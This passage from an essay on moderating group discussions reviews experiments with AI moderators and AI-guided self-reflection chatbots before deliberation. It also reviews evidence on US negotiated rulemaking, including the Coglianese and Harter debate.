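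When the bot appeared as a moderator, the average number of different arguments rose from 14.7 to 16.2 in the first experiment and from 15.4 to 17.4 in the second. Telling people the bot was an AI made no significant difference. The bot did not make participation more equal. In the second experiment, people in groups with a bot felt they had less opportunity to take part, and in three of its four versions they rated the discussion as less representative of different views.

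Something similar may happen with human facilitators. *Reason Against the Machine* (2021), a review of research on large online discussions, warns that excessive moderation can make people censor themselves and see the process as less fair. In the Do Not Track group, Peter Swire lost the advertisers' trust after he began circulating drafts, though they had larger reasons to be unhappy. A chair who thinks the group has overlooked an argument could ask a member to present it.

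Another approach uses AI before the meeting. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. All participants then discussed a disputed policy in 391 groups of three.

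A language model scored the discussions for qualities such as how well people justified their opinions and whether they respected counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. This means about 62 percent of the chatbot groups did better than the typical video group. The benefit was larger, at 0.38, in groups whose members disagreed at the start, and the researchers found none in groups whose members were all on one side.

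The model that ran the chatbot also scored the discussions, so its scores may have favoured people who had picked up its style. Li and colleagues checked the scores against another Google model and had people check 108 messages, which reduces but doesn't remove this concern.

Reflecting alone did not measurably improve the discussion. Before the discussion, people who had written their answers alone held slightly more extreme positions than those who had watched the video. This is a reason to doubt that a suspended person will become more moderate just by having time to think. A conversation with someone who asks good questions might help more, and a chair could offer that without suspending anybody.

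### Participants with nothing at stake

Most people in these experiments had little to gain or lose from the outcome. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied three large events on the Stanford platform, whose participants were recruited by polling firms and paid for their time. Two of the events, on the metaverse and generative AI, were held with Meta, but the people discussing the rules were members of the public, not Meta's competitors. Li and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour, with a $2 bonus for the most active.

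The experiments don't show how an engineer at a standards meeting would behave if the group were about to reject a technology she had spent years on.

The researchers also did not place anyone in the groups with instructions to obstruct. They could do this fairly easily, for example by promising one member of each group a secret bonus if the group failed to agree by the deadline, then comparing a human chair, a speaking queue and no moderation. Some groups should contain a sincere dissenter instead, because a method that silenced dissenters as well as obstructors would be a poor one. The researchers would have to tell all participants about the deception afterwards.

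### Negotiating rules with the people they affect

Negotiated rule-making in the United States offers evidence from people who did have something at stake. Normally an agency drafts a regulation, asks the public for comments and then issues a final version. In a negotiated process, it first invites companies, campaign groups and other affected interests to agree on a draft, usually with a neutral facilitator.

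Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, an agency that wants to negotiate a regulation with a committee must first consider whether it can find representatives who are willing to negotiate in good faith. This is a sensible question, but the agency has to predict people's intentions before seeing how they behave. The agency can nominate a facilitator, but the committee has to approve the choice. Consensus normally requires every interest to agree, so any of them can block a deal. If the committee doesn't reach consensus, the agency can still write the regulation itself, so a company gains less from obstruction than the advertisers did in the Do Not Track group.

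In 1997, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese found little evidence that negotiating regulations saved time or prevented lawsuits, the benefits its supporters had expected. The Environmental Protection Agency's negotiated regulations had taken almost as long as its others, and six of the 12 it had completed ended up in court. He argued that negotiation also creates new disputes over who gets a seat, for example, or whether the agency has kept to the agreement.

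Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped develop the method, replied in 2000 that Coglianese had measured the time wrongly and that the lawsuits were less serious than their number suggested. Coglianese defended his findings in another article. They disagreed partly over which regulations to count, and with only 12 regulations, that choice can change the result considerably.

Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin interviewed people who had worked on eight negotiated and six conventional regulations at the same agency. Those who had negotiated were more satisfied and reported learning more. This helps people who have to keep working together, but Coglianese has argued that participants' satisfaction does not prove that a regulation is good. People who were left out of the negotiations might also have given different answers.

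Agencies choose which regulations to negotiate, so neither comparison is a fair test of the method. An agency might pick subjects where a deal already looks likely, or ones so contentious that it wants help. The comparisons also can't isolate the facilitator's contribution, because the negotiated process differs from the usual one in several other ways, such as having a committee that works by consensus. A better test would compare similar negotiations with and without a neutral facilitator, and record who delayed each one and why.
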